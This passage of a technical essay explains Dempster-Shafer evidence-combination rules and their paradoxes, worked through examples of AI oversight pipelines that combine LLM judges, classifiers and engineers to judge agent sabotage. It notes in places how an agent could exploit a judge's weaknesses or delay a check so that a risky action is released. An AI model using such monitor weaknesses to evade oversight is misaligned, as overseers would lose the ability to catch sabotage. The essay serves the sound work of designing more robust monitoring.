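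m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − K)

where K is the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C that do not overlap.

Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, note that the rule is attractive to engineers because software can combine sources one at a time and in any order. If the sources conflict completely (K = 1), the formula divides zero by zero and gives no result.

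Shafer justifies both the multiplication and the division with partly reliable witnesses. Suppose again that the engineer reports that the deletion is safe and is reliable with probability 0.8, while a judge reports that it is harmful and is reliable with probability 0.6. If their reliabilities are independent, both are reliable with probability 0.48, only the engineer with 0.32, only the judge with 0.12, and neither with 0.08. But two reliable witnesses cannot contradict each other, so the first case did not occur. Ordinary Bayesian conditioning on this fact divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.52. The result is 0.62 on safe, 0.23 on harmful and 0.15 uncommitted, the same as Dempster's rule gives.

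For evidence with more than two readings, Shafer replaces the witness with a message in a randomly chosen code. The recipient knows how probable each code is but not which one the sender used, and so decodes the message with each of them. This version also shows that whoever chooses the message must not systematically mislead the recipient, for instance by knowing the codes and picking a message that decodes to a falsehood under most of them. An AI agent that knows a judge's weaknesses and shapes its actions to exploit them would violate this condition, even if the judge's errors were independent of every other source's.

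### What the rule assumes about independence

On a frame with two possibilities, the plausibility of safe is the mass on safe plus the uncommitted mass. Before the division by 1 − K, four products contribute to the combined plausibility of safe:

m₁(safe) m₂(safe) + m₁(safe) m₂(frame) + m₁(frame) m₂(safe) + m₁(frame) m₂(frame)

This sum factors into [m₁(safe) + m₁(frame)] × [m₂(safe) + m₂(frame)], which is Pl₁(safe) × Pl₂(safe). The same steps for harmful give Pl₁(harmful) × Pl₂(harmful). Both are then divided by the same 1 − K, which cancels in their ratio:

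Pl(safe) / Pl(harmful) = [Pl₁(safe) / Pl₁(harmful)] × [Pl₂(safe) / Pl₂(harmful)]

The classifier's ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 and the judge's is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the combined ratio is 1.5 in favor of safe.

Naive Bayes, a simple classification method, multiplies likelihood ratios in the same way. This is valid if the signals are independent among safe actions and among harmful ones, and Dempster's rule needs much the same assumption. If a pipeline ran the same judge ten times on the same record and got the same reading, the rule would raise the ratio in favor of harm from 2:1 to 1,024:1. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalizes the rule by allowing joint distributions of the two sources' masses other than the product. If two copies of the judge always give the same reading, all the joint mass lies on matching pairs and belief in harm stays at 0.6, whereas multiplying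 the masses raises it to 0.79.

Pearl extends the link to larger frames. The plausibilities of the single possibilities behave like likelihoods, and they are the only part of the mass function that affects the result once a pipeline combines the evidence with an ordinary prior. For example, the classifier's reading has a plausibility ratio of 3, and so does a very different reading that puts 2/3 on safe and nothing on harmful, with 1/3 uncommitted. Either reading lowers a 1 percent prior probability of harm to 0.34 percent. Pearl therefore asks why anyone should carry the full mass functions when multiplying likelihoods is simpler. One answer is that people find it easier to say how strongly evidence supports a conclusion than to estimate a likelihood ratio, and Pearl accepts that belief functions may help translate between the two.

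The comparison with naive Bayes also shows which inputs the rule cannot handle. Suppose 90 percent of all deletions are safe, and the same percentage holds for this agent's deletions and for deletions made at night. Learning that a deletion was made by this agent, or that it was made at night, then gives no reason to change the 90 percent estimate. If the two facts are independent in the naive Bayes sense, learning both should not change it either. But applying Dempster's rule to the two percentages as mass functions gives 0.81 / 0.82, or almost 99 percent, because the calculation counts the base rate as two separate pieces of evidence. Shafer says that the rule does not suit a group of belief functions if more than one consists of known frequencies for the question itself. An LLM judge's "90 percent safe" may well include a base rate in this way, and we cannot tell from the number alone.

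Wang (1994) argues in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* that two of the theory's claims contradict each other: that probability functions are special cases of belief functions, and that Dempster's rule can combine belief functions based on distinct bodies of evidence. Shafer's restriction narrows the second claim, because distinct evidence is no longer enough for the rule to apply. *On the mathematical theory of evidence and Dempster's rule of combination* (2011) finds that applying the rule directly to sources can contradict the probability calculus, but that combining them differently can restore consistency.

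### Zadeh's example with two judges

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, two doctors agree that a patient is very unlikely to have a brain tumor, but one is nearly certain of meningitis and the other of concussion. Combining their opinions with the rule implies that the patient has a tumor. Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün note in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* that this problem has motivated many replacement rules.

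The same can happen with two LLM judges. Suppose an agent edits a backup script, and the script no longer copies some files. The edit may be benign because nobody needs those files, or it may be an accidental bug or sabotage. One judge assigns a mass of 0.99 to benign and 0.01 to sabotage. The other assigns 0.99 to an accidental bug and 0.01 to sabotage. The judges overlap only on sabotage, where the product of their masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining mass is conflict, so K = 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − K, which gives sabotage a mass of 1.

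Relabeling the possibilities gives a more dangerous case than a false accusation of sabotage, which would at least prompt an investigation. If one judge assigns 0.99 to sabotage and 0.01 to benign, and the other assigns 0.99 to a bug and 0.01 to benign, Dempster's rule assigns 1 to benign. The pipeline then releases the edit even though both judges were almost sure that something was wrong with it.

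The problem comes from the zeros and the rescaling, not from belief functions. Each judge's zero rules out the other's preferred explanation, and the rescaling inflates whatever is left. All the masses here are on single possibilities, so they are ordinary probabilities. Multiplying them gives 0.99 × 0 for benign, 0 × 0.99 for a bug and 0.01 × 0.01 for sabotage, and rescaling the products to add up to 1 makes sabotage certain. A naive Bayes calculation with equal priors gives the same result if it treats the judges' numbers as likelihoods.

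Tiny changes to the zeros greatly change the result. If each judge moves 0.001 from its preferred explanation to the one it had ruled out, the probability of sabotage falls from 100 percent to 4.8 percent. Moving 0.0001 instead gives 34 percent, and moving 0.00001 gives 83 percent. No realistic test of a judge could tell these amounts apart.

Defenders of the rule reply that its answer is right for the inputs. If one judge has proved that the edit was not an accident, and the other has proved that it was not benign, sabotage is the only explanation left, however unlikely it seemed at first. This reasoning is sound, but an LLM judge that assigns zero to an explanation has rarely proved it false. The judge may not have considered the explanation, or software may have rounded a small number down to zero.

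In a related reply in 2005, the computer scientist Rolf Haenni argued that Zadeh had modeled the doctors' evidence wrongly. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, works through a remodeled version in which meningitis and concussion each keep a plausibility of 0.99, while the tumor's is only about 0.02. Assuming that at least one doctor is right gives the same figures, whereas Dempster's rule assumes that both are. The weaker assumption removes the paradox, but it can also make agreement lower the combined belief. If two judges each put 0.9 on harm and leave 0.1 uncommitted, their combined belief in harm is only 0.81.

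Smets would skip the division and leave the 0.9999 on the empty set, as a sign that the list of possibilities is incomplete or a source is wrong. Shafer prefers to add a possibility that no source has ruled out. If every set given mass in the backup-script example also includes "some other explanation", the sets always overlap and K is 0. The rule then puts 0.9999 on "other" alone and 0.0001 on the pair of sabotage and "other". Either approach would stop the false accusation and could trigger a human review. Adding a possibility helps when the list is incomplete, but it doesn't correct for an unreliable judge. If the edit was an accidental bug and the first judge made a mistake, Shafer's version puts almost all the mass on a false conclusion.

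### Discounting unreliable sources

Discounting deals with unreliable sources by moving part of their mass to the whole frame, where it is uncommitted. If a source has reliability r, discounting multiplies every mass by r and adds the remaining 1 − r to the whole frame. With a reliability of 0.9, the first judge in the backup-script example has 0.891 on benign, 0.009 on sabotage and 0.1 uncommitted. The second has 0.891 on a bug, 0.009 on sabotage and 0.1 uncommitted.

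Dempster's rule then gives the following products:

- Benign gets 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891, and a bug gets the same.
- Sabotage gets 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.001881.
- The whole frame keeps 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The non-conflicting products add up to 0.190081, so K is about 0.81. Dividing each product by that total assigns 0.469 each to benign and bug and 0.010 to sabotage, and leaves 0.053 uncommitted. The result reflects the judges' reports, which strongly supported two explanations and treated the third as remote.

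Discounting works because it lets the contradiction lower the judges' estimated reliability. Each judge's chance of being reliable falls from 90 percent before combination to about 47 percent afterwards, since one of them is almost certainly wrong and nothing indicates which. Without discounting, the calculation has to treat both as reliable whatever they report.

The table shows how the result changes when both judges have a different reliability.

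| Reliability of each judge | Benign | Bug | Sabotage | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.007 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The paradox returns only at reliabilities that no present judge is likely to have, so a rough estimate of reliability is enough to avoid it. Choosing between the judges requires a more precise estimate. If the first judge's reliability is 0.9 and the second's is 0.6, benign gets 0.77 and a bug gets 0.13. Benign comes out ahead because of the reliability figures, not because of anything in the judges' reports.

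Discounting does not explain where these reliability figures come from. Shafer bases them on track records. If witnesses like this one have proved reliable 90 percent of the time, even on quite different subjects, the present witness gets 0.9. For an LLM judge, developers could count correct verdicts on past cases, but this accuracy can overstate reliability in Shafer's sense, because an unreliable witness can be right by luck. For example, a judge that is reliable on 80 percent of two-way questions and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right, has an accuracy of 90 percent but a reliability of only 0.8.

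A judge's measured reliability also depends on the choice of past cases. A judge may do well on ordinary bugs and badly on disguised sabotage, for which there may be few confirmed examples. On a question that its input cannot settle, such as Xu's coin-toss leaks, its reliability is 0 whatever its overall record. Discounting each judge separately still assumes that the judges are independent, so it does not correct for errors they share.

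### An alarm that leaves no trace

Another precaution is to refuse to combine sources when K is high. Shafer agrees that too much conflict signals a problem, but points out that conflict normally grows as more evidence comes in, so how much is too much depends on the amount of evidence. K is also an imperfect measure of disagreement, since two judges that both report even odds agree completely but still have a K of 0.5.

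A paradox published in 2012 does not depend on high conflict at all. Dezert, Wang and Tchamova, in *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, challenge the rule with an example that Tchamova and Dezert also work through in full. The frame is {A, B, C}, and the sources have these masses:

| Set | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | a | 0 |
| {A, B} | 1 − a | b₁ |
| {C} | 0 | 1 − b₁ − b₂ |
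| {A, B, C} | 0 | b₂ |

Neither of source 1's sets contains C, so all of source 2's mass on {C} becomes conflict, and K = 1 − b₁ − b₂. Source 2's other two sets contain both A and B, so intersecting a source 1 set with either of them leaves the source 1 set unchanged. Before rescaling, {A} therefore has mass a(b₁ + b₂) and {A, B} has (1 − a)(b₁ + b₂). Dividing by 1 − K, which equals b₁ + b₂, gives a and 1 − a, the same masses source 1 started with, whether K is 0.05 or 0.95.

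In the backup-script example, let A be benign, B an accidental bug and C sabotage. Source 1 is a classifier trained only to tell harmless edits from bugs. It puts 0.6 on benign and 0.4 on {benign, bug}. Source 2 is a judge that puts 0.8 on sabotage and 0.1 each on {benign, bug} and {benign, bug, sabotage}. The combined result is 0.6 on benign and 0.4 on {benign, bug}, the same as the classifier's assignment alone. It stays the same even if the judge puts 0.99 on sabotage. Further alarms cannot raise the belief in sabotage above zero, because a possibility with zero plausibility in one source keeps zero plausibility in every later combination.

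Tchamova and Dezert reject one defense of the rule. According to this defense, if source 1 has ruled out C, the only open question is whether the answer is A or B, and source 2 has no evidence on that. Restricted to {A, B}, source 2's mass function is vacuous, so it should have no effect. They call this reasoning fallacious because it turns source 1's partial knowledge into absolute truth and then revises source 2 to fit. They argue that both sources should influence the result, since both are assumed to be equally reliable.

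The defense correctly explains the arithmetic. A Bayesian who gave C a probability of zero and then received evidence that could not distinguish A from B would not change any probabilities either. Two equally reliable sources need not have equal influence, because one may provide more information than the other about the question that remains. But the defense does not justify entering the classifier's zero in the first place, because the classifier did not test for sabotage and so gave no grounds for ruling it out.

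Discounting the classifier to a reliability of 0.9 restores the judge's influence. The combined belief in sabotage is then 0.29 when the judge assigns 0.8 to sabotage, and 0.91 when it assigns 0.99. A better remedy here would be to assign the classifier's mass to sets that match what it can detect. If its 0.6 means only "no sign of an ordinary bug", that mass belongs on {benign, sabotage}, and its uninformative 0.4 belongs on the whole frame.

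Tchamova and Dezert go further and present a theorem that the theory rests on a logical contradiction. They argue that the rule lets each source exclude possibilities with certainty, yet gives no answer when two sources together exclude every possibility. This does not show that the theory is inconsistent. The rule gives no answer in that case because it assumes both sources are fully reliable, which is impossible if together they exclude every possibility. Conditional probability is likewise undefined when the condition has probability zero. In a joint paper with Wang, Dezert and colleagues conclude more modestly that the rule suits only certain situations, which still need to be identified.

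Aragão and Alcântara (2024) continue the dispute in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, which retells the example as a disagreement between two doctors and proposes another way of combining their opinions. They report that the result differs from the first doctor's opinion but still gives C a value of zero. So a different rule may still give zero to a possibility that one source has excluded.

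### The dispute over the rule's justification

Some critics object to the rule's foundations rather than to particular results. Voorbraak (1995), in *Combining Unreliable Pieces of Evidence*, argues that the rule is invalid and can fail to support conclusions that seem acceptable, because applying it introduces unrealistic, unstated assumptions. Voorbraak concedes that some assumptions may be needed to reach any conclusion.

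Supporters have tried to make the rule's assumptions explicit. Wilson's *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (1993) showed that two fairly simple assumptions are enough to determine the rule. Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat's *Understanding Evidential Reasoning* (1992) interpreted the calculus in terms of classical probability. In that model, one witness's reliability and report must be independent of the other's, except that two reliable witnesses cannot contradict each other.

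These results counter the claim that the rule is arbitrary, but they don't show that real sources meet the conditions. Shafer also doubts that the probabilistic model is a good foundation. It requires probabilities for what each witness would report and for whether the reported event occurs, and often there is no evidence for either. Shafer grants that Pearl's objection to the probability of provability would be convincing if someone had all these probabilities.

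Pearl also questions the division by 1 − K, which is legitimate only if contradictory combinations are impossible, as they are when two witnesses describe the same fact. Pearl's counterexample is a construction project in which several resources may become unavailable. A contradiction then means that the project cannot meet all its constraints, which may well happen, but dividing by 1 − K assumes that it won't. Both kinds of problem arise in oversight. Two judges who disagree about whether an edit was sabotage cannot both be right, so it makes sense to discard the contradictory case. But if a pipeline were estimating whether an agent can satisfy both a security policy and a deadline, it would have to keep that case, because the conflict is the outcome it needs to predict.

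Pearl also objects that belief in an outcome can rise to the same value whichever way a question is answered. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter guesses which by tossing a fair coin, with heads for ham and tails for turkey. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's probability of winning is 1/2, but his belief in winning is 0, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. His belief rises to 1/2 if he learns that the sandwich is ham, because heads then guarantees a win, and also if he learns that it is turkey, because tails then does. K is 0 throughout, so the division has no effect.

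Pearl calls this the "spoiled sandwich" effect, because a belief should be sandwiched between the values it would take under two opposite assumptions. Someone who acted on belief alone would pay to learn which assumption was true, even though either answer would have the same effect. Similarly, a pipeline that released an action only when its belief that the action was safe exceeded a threshold could spend money on a check that would raise this belief whatever the result.

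A version of Monty Hall with three prisoners has a similar result. One of them will be executed, and a guard tells the first prisoner the name of one of the other two who will go free. Whichever name the guard gives, Dempster's rule raises the belief that the first prisoner will be executed from 1/3 to 1/2. Shafer replies that the guard's choice is biased, like the Monty Hall host's, so neither the rule nor ordinary conditioning applies.

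That reply does not cover the sandwich, where nobody selects the information. Shafer points out that conditioning a whole family of probability distributions also violates the principle Pearl relies on, and argues that the principle matters mainly when a plan fixes in advance what one may learn. He admits that, with such a plan, it seems odd that a belief certain to rise has not risen already. Everyday testimony usually comes without a plan, but an oversight pipeline normally has a fixed list of checks with known possible outcomes. Pearl's objection is therefore more serious for oversight than for the unexpected evidence Shafer has in mind.

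*The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992), a reply to both Pearl and Shafer, accepts that Pearl's argument holds under its own assumptions, but questions whether degrees of belief must always have a meaning independent of how someone arrived at them. In a 1999 message, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, Pearl still read belief as the probability of provability, also called the "probability of necessity", and wrote that this reading makes clear where belief functions would be useful. In oversight, they might help in deciding whether to accuse an agent of sabotage, a decision that should depend on whether the evidence leaves any other explanation.

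## Other rules: where the conflicting mass goes

Dempster's rule discards the mass that two sources jointly put on incompatible possibilities and rescales the rest. Other rules keep this mass and differ in where they put it. In the backup deletion example, the engineer puts 0.8 on safe and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while the LLM judge puts 0.6 on harmful and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Multiplying these masses and intersecting their sets gives 0.32 to safe, 0.12 to harmful and 0.08 to the whole frame, with the remaining 0.48 in conflict.

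| Rule | Treatment of the 0.48 | Safe | Harmful | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it and rescales the rest | 0.615 | 0.231 | 0.154 |
| Yager, Dubois–Prade | Moves it to the whole frame | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Smets | Leaves it on the empty set | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| PCR5 | Returns it to safe and harmful, 4:3 | 0.594 | 0.326 | 0.08 |
| Murphy | Averages the sources before combining | 0.526 | 0.355 | 0.118 |
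| Disjunctive | Moves it, and all other mass, to the whole frame | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cumulative fusion | Adds up counts of evidence instead | 0.615 | 0.231 | 0.154 |

If the pipeline released actions with a belief in safe above 0.6, Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion would let the deletion through, and all the other rules would stop it.

Smarandache and Dezert's *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* gives a general formula that covers several of these rules. It multiplies the masses and intersects their sets, then adds a chosen share of the conflict to each set. Any shares that add up to 1 define a rule, so there are infinitely many rules. Dempster's rule also fits the formula, because rescaling divides the 0.48 among safe, harmful and the whole frame in the ratio 8:3:2, the ratio of the masses they already had. Smarandache and Dezert propose five rules of their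 own, but concede that "any fusion combination rule is at some degree ad-hoc". Choosing among the rules requires an assumption about the sources.

### Treating the conflict as ignorance

Yager's rule assigns the conflicting mass to the whole frame. It is the right choice if a contradiction does not indicate which source failed, or whether both did. The engineer's and the judge's claims then count only to the extent that the other source did not contradict them, which leaves a mass of 0.56 uncommitted.

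The Dubois–Prade rule assumes that both sources are reliable when their claims are compatible, and that one of them is right when their claims conflict. It therefore moves the mass from each conflicting pair of claims to the union of the two sets. When the frame contains only safe and harmful, this union is the whole frame, so the result is the same as Yager's.

The two rules give different results on larger frames. Suppose the question is whether an edit to the backup script is benign, an accidental bug or sabotage. The engineer puts 0.8 on benign, the judge puts 0.6 on a bug, and both leave the rest uncommitted, as before. The Dubois–Prade rule assigns the conflicting mass of 0.48 to the pair {benign, bug}, so sabotage has a plausibility of only 0.08. Yager's rule assigns it to all three possibilities, which raises the plausibility of sabotage to 0.56. The lower figure is justified only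 if the engineer or the judge is right, and it is possible that neither looked for sabotage.

Smets's version, the transferable belief model, leaves the 0.48 on the empty set. This suits an incomplete frame, in which the truth may be something nobody listed. For example, the agent might change its command between the two checks, so that the engineer approved moving the backups and the judge objected to deleting them. Both would be right, and whether "the action" is safe would have no single answer.

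Mass on the empty set is useful as a warning, but it equals K, so it is just as imperfect a measure of disagreement. Combining five identical copies of the classifier's reading (0.7 on safe, 0.1 on harmful, 0.2 uncommitted) puts 0.41 on the empty set. *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (2018) calls this "auto-conflict". The pipeline also has to remove this mass before it can calculate a probability, and removing it by rescaling gives Dempster's result again.

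### Dividing the conflict between the claims

PCR5, one of Smarandache and Dezert's five rules, returns each piece of conflict to the claims that produced it, in proportion to their masses. For two sources, *Tracking object's type changes with fuzzy based fusion rule* (2009) gives the formula

m(X) = m₁₂(X) + sum over all Y incompatible with X of [m₁(X)² m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)² m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y))]

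where m₁₂(X) is the mass of X after multiplying and intersecting. For safe, this adds 0.8² × 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.274 to the 0.32. Harmful gets the other 0.206 of the conflict. The whole frame gets nothing because, as *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) explains, it overlaps every set and so never takes part in a contradiction. For the same reason, a vacuous signal does not change the result.

The proportional split lacks a justification like Shafer's story of the partly reliable witnesses. In that story, the engineer alone is reliable with probability 0.32 and the judge alone with probability 0.12, so the odds are 8:3 in the engineer's favor. PCR5 instead divides the conflicting mass 4:3. That split would be right if each one's chance of being correct when they contradict each other were proportional to its mass, but nothing in the reports shows that it is.

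PCR5 also leaves only 0.08 of the mass uncommitted, about half as much as Dempster's rule. The pipeline could treat a wide gap between belief and plausibility as a sign that its sources conflict, but PCR5 keeps the gap narrow no matter how strongly they conflict.

PCR5's main advantage is that it cannot erase an alarm. In the earlier paradox, a judge put 0.8 on sabotage, but belief in sabotage stayed at 0 under Dempster's rule because a classifier had ruled it out. PCR5 raises this belief to 0.49. Yager's and the Dubois–Prade rules leave the belief at 0 but raise the plausibility to 0.8, so a pipeline using them would have to monitor plausibility to detect the alarm.

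### Averaging, and trusting only one source

Murphy's rule first averages the masses, which gives 0.4 on safe, 0.3 on harmful and 0.3 uncommitted. It then uses Dempster's rule to combine this average with itself n − 1 times for n sources, so once for two. Averaging makes sense if all the sources are equally good and any of them may occasionally fail, because one source that wrongly assigns zero to a possibility can no longer rule it out. But the repeated combination treats the average as if n independent sources had each reported it.

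Murphy's rule is also sensitive to missing signals. If the pipeline adds a vacuous entry for a classifier that timed out, belief in safe falls from 0.526 to 0.477 and the uncommitted mass rises from 0.118 to 0.201. Smarandache and Dezert hold that under any good rule, adding a vacuous signal should leave the result unchanged.

The disjunctive rule makes the weakest assumption, that at least one source is reliable. It assigns each product of masses to the union of the two sets instead of their intersection. As Cuzzolin notes, the combined belief in any set is then the product of the sources' beliefs in it. The engineer's belief in safe is 0.8 and the judge's is 0, so the combined belief is 0. The combined belief in harmful is also 0. A single vacuous entry would cancel any amount of other evidence, because its belief in every proper subset of the frame is 0. The rule may suit an investigation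 into which of two instruments is broken, but an oversight pipeline that used it for every action would rarely have grounds to release anything.

*Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) similarly matches rules to assumptions about the sources. It recommends multiplying and intersecting when the sources are reliable and independent, the disjunctive rule when at least one is reliable, and averaging or Denœux's cautious rule when they are dependent.

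### Adding up observations

Cumulative fusion comes from subjective logic, which can express opinions as counts of observations. With the constant W = 2, the engineer's report corresponds to eight observations of safety, which put 8/10 = 0.8 on safe and leave 2/10 = 0.2 uncommitted. The judge's report corresponds to three observations of harm. Adding the counts gives eight observations for safety and three against, which put 8/13 = 0.615 on safe and 3/13 = 0.231 on harmful, and leave 2/13 = 0.154 uncommitted.

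These are exactly the figures that Dempster's rule gives. The formulas show why. If b, d and u are each source's masses on safe, on harmful and on the whole frame, cumulative fusion gives

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Dempster's rule adds b₁b₂ to the numerator and b₁b₂ + d₁d₂ to the denominator. Both products measure agreement, and both are 0 here because the engineer puts no mass on harmful and the judge puts none on safe. If each source leaves some mass uncommitted, the two methods match only if the sources commit no mass to the same possibility.

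When sources agree, Dempster's rule gives a higher belief than cumulative fusion. If two judges each put 0.6 on harmful and leave 0.4 uncommitted, Dempster's rule gives a belief in harm of 0.84. Cumulative fusion counts six observations of harm and gives 6/8 = 0.75. The results also differ when sources give mixed readings. For the classifier and judge in the earlier multiplication table, the belief in safe is 0.57 under Dempster's rule and 0.5 under cumulative fusion.

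According to *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), cumulative fusion is equivalent to updating a Dirichlet distribution, the standard Bayesian model for estimating the frequencies of several outcomes. The sources should therefore have seen separate samples of the same process, such as two logs from different periods of how often an agent's deletions caused damage. Cumulative fusion is less suitable when the engineer and the judge examine a single deletion, because neither has a sample of outcomes.

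van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, also cover averaging fusion, which takes the mean of the counts instead of their sum. The engineer and the judge then have four observations of safety and one and a half of harm between them, or 0.533 on safe, 0.2 on harmful and 0.267 uncommitted. This operator is for sources that have seen the same evidence.

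### When the order of arrival matters

A live pipeline rarely gets all its signals at once. A classifier may answer in milliseconds, an LLM judge in seconds and an engineer after an hour, and retries change the order. If the pipeline updates its result with each new signal, it needs an associative rule, meaning one that gives the same result however the signals are grouped. Dempster's rule, Smets's rule, the disjunctive rule and cumulative fusion are associative, but Yager's rule, the Dubois–Prade rule and PCR5 are not.

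Suppose an automated test of the deletion also puts 0.5 on safe and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The table shows the resulting belief in safe if the pipeline combines all three signals one at a time.

| Rule | Judge's alarm arrives first or second | Judge's alarm arrives last |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Yager | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| PCR5 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

With a release threshold of 0.5, Yager's rule would allow or stop the deletion depending on which check finished last. The rule turns conflict into uncommitted mass, which then looks the same as a lack of evidence. If another reassuring signal arrives afterwards, it moves part of this mass to "safe". If the alarm comes last, all of this mass stays uncommitted.

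An auditor who reran the same signals in a different order could get a different answer, which makes decisions hard to reproduce. An agent that could slow down one of the checks could also influence the result without changing any verdict.

Smarandache and Dezert's remedy is to store the result of multiplying and intersecting, including the conflict, and to combine each new signal with that stored result. The pipeline redistributes the conflict only when it has to produce an answer. With Yager's rule, this assigns 0.36 to "safe" regardless of the order in which the signals are combined. PCR5 also requires a record of which claims produced the conflict, so the pipeline should keep the original signals too.

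A similar problem affects some operators in subjective logic. One variant of cumulative fusion ends by replacing the combined opinion with the most uncertain opinion that gives the same probability. With a base rate of 0.5, this changes the combined opinion of the engineer and the judge from 0.615 on safe, 0.231 on harmful and 0.154 uncommitted to 0.385, 0 and 0.615. If a pipeline does this before the next signal arrives, that signal gets too much influence. Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore advise combining all the evidence first, and repeating the whole calculation if more arrives.

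The order in which opinions are combined may still matter in current systems. In *Multi-View Trust Evaluation for Collaborator Selection via Evidential Deep Learning*, Zhu and Wang (2026) estimate how far a networked device can be trusted with a task, based on its record with other devices. Their formula averages the evidence behind two opinions, and they apply it "iteratively across all views". If software adds opinions one at a time this way, the last one gets half the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. For the engineer, the judge and the automated test, the belief in safe would be 0.62 if the engineer's opinion came last, 0.52 if the test's did and 0.42 if the judge's did. Averaging all three at once gives 0.53.

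In Zhu and Wang's simulation of 200 devices, their system's accuracy fell from 85.7 to 68.6 percent when they reversed the records in half of each device's views. A rival system that used Dempster's rule lost the most accuracy. The systems also used different neural networks, so the test does not isolate the effect of the combination rule.

### One judge counted five times

Most of these rules do not correct for repeated evidence, which is a separate problem from conflict. Suppose a pipeline runs the judge five times on the same record, and each run assigns 0.6 of its mass to "harmful" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies the uncommitted masses to get 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01, so belief in harm rises to about 0.99. Because the five verdicts do not conflict, rules that differ from Dempster's only in how they treat conflict give the same figure.

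| Rule | Belief in harm after five copies |
|---|---|
| Dempster, Yager, Dubois–Prade, PCR5, Murphy | 0.99 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.88 |
| Averaging fusion, cautious rule | 0.60 |
| Disjunctive | 0.08 |

Repeating the judge's verdict can reverse a decision. Combining one copy of the verdict with the engineer's report under Dempster's rule gives safe 0.615 and harmful 0.231. With five copies, safe gets 0.04 and harmful gets 0.95, even though the extra copies add no new information about the deletion.

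Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, proposed the cautious rule for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap. Like Dempster's rule, it gives the same result in any order. Unlike Dempster's rule, it is idempotent, which means that combining a reading with itself leaves it unchanged. It works in three steps:

1. Split each mass function into elementary pieces, each of which supports one set and leaves the rest of its mass uncommitted. The uncommitted part is the piece's weight, w, so a smaller weight means stronger support.
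2. For each set, keep only the smallest weight that any source gives it.
3. Combine the remaining pieces by multiplying and intersecting, and rescale if there is conflict.

The judge's verdict is a single piece, with a weight of 0.4 for harmful. The smallest of five such weights is still 0.4, so belief in harm stays at 0.6. For a two-way frame, the weight for safe is m(frame) / [m(safe) + m(frame)], and the weight for harmful uses m(harmful) in place of m(safe). The classifier's reading of 0.7 for safe, 0.1 for harmful and 0.2 for the frame splits into a piece for safe with weight 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 and a piece for harmful with weight 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67. Combining these two pieces under Dempster's rule restores the original reading.

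The cautious rule does not reduce disagreement. The engineer supports only "safe" and the judge only "harmful", so the rule has no weaker piece of evidence to drop, and the result after rescaling is again 0.615, 0.231 and 0.154.

The cautious rule does not strengthen a belief when independent sources agree on it. Two independent judges who each put 0.6 on harmful should together give 0.84, but the rule leaves belief in harm at 0.6. A third judge who puts 0.5 on harmful would add nothing. The rule also requires every source to leave some mass uncommitted, so a pipeline has to discount an ordinary probability before using it. The splitting takes more computation than Dempster's rule, as *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* points out, though this hardly matters with two possibilities.

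*Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015) recommends the cautious rule and simple averaging for dependent sources, and Dempster's and Yager's rules for independent ones. *Idempotent conjunctive and disjunctive combination of belief functions by distance minimization* argues that idempotent rules are most needed in decentralized networks, where a report may arrive by several routes and nobody can trace its origin. An oversight pipeline can usually record which model produced each verdict and from which input, so it can drop exact repeats and still count independent support in full. Dropping repeats does not help when different judges make the same mistakes.

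### PCR5 and subjective logic in a chatbot

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, September 2026) describes a research prototype that uses two of these methods side by side. The prototype is designed to detect when people trust a chatbot more or less than it deserves. It estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness from technical evidence and the user's trust from behavior and ratings. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, it warns the user and may also instruct the chatbot to explain or correct itself.

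The technical side uses the frame {trustworthy, untrustworthy}. A favorable event starts with masses of 0.7 on trustworthy, 0.1 on untrustworthy and 0.2 uncommitted, and an unfavorable event swaps the first two. The system adjusts these masses for severity, discounts them and combines them with PCR5. Ding and colleagues chose PCR5 because they feared that the rescaling in Dempster's rule would let favorable evidence overwhelm unfavorable evidence.

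The choice of rule noticeably affects the score. Every session began with 0.85 of the mass on trustworthy and 0.15 uncommitted, which CRiDiT converts to a score of 0.925. With the published settings, one unfavorable event of maximum severity lowers the score to 0.73 under PCR5, but only to 0.81 under Dempster's rule. This difference of 0.08 is about as large as the thresholds that trigger a warning, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.08.

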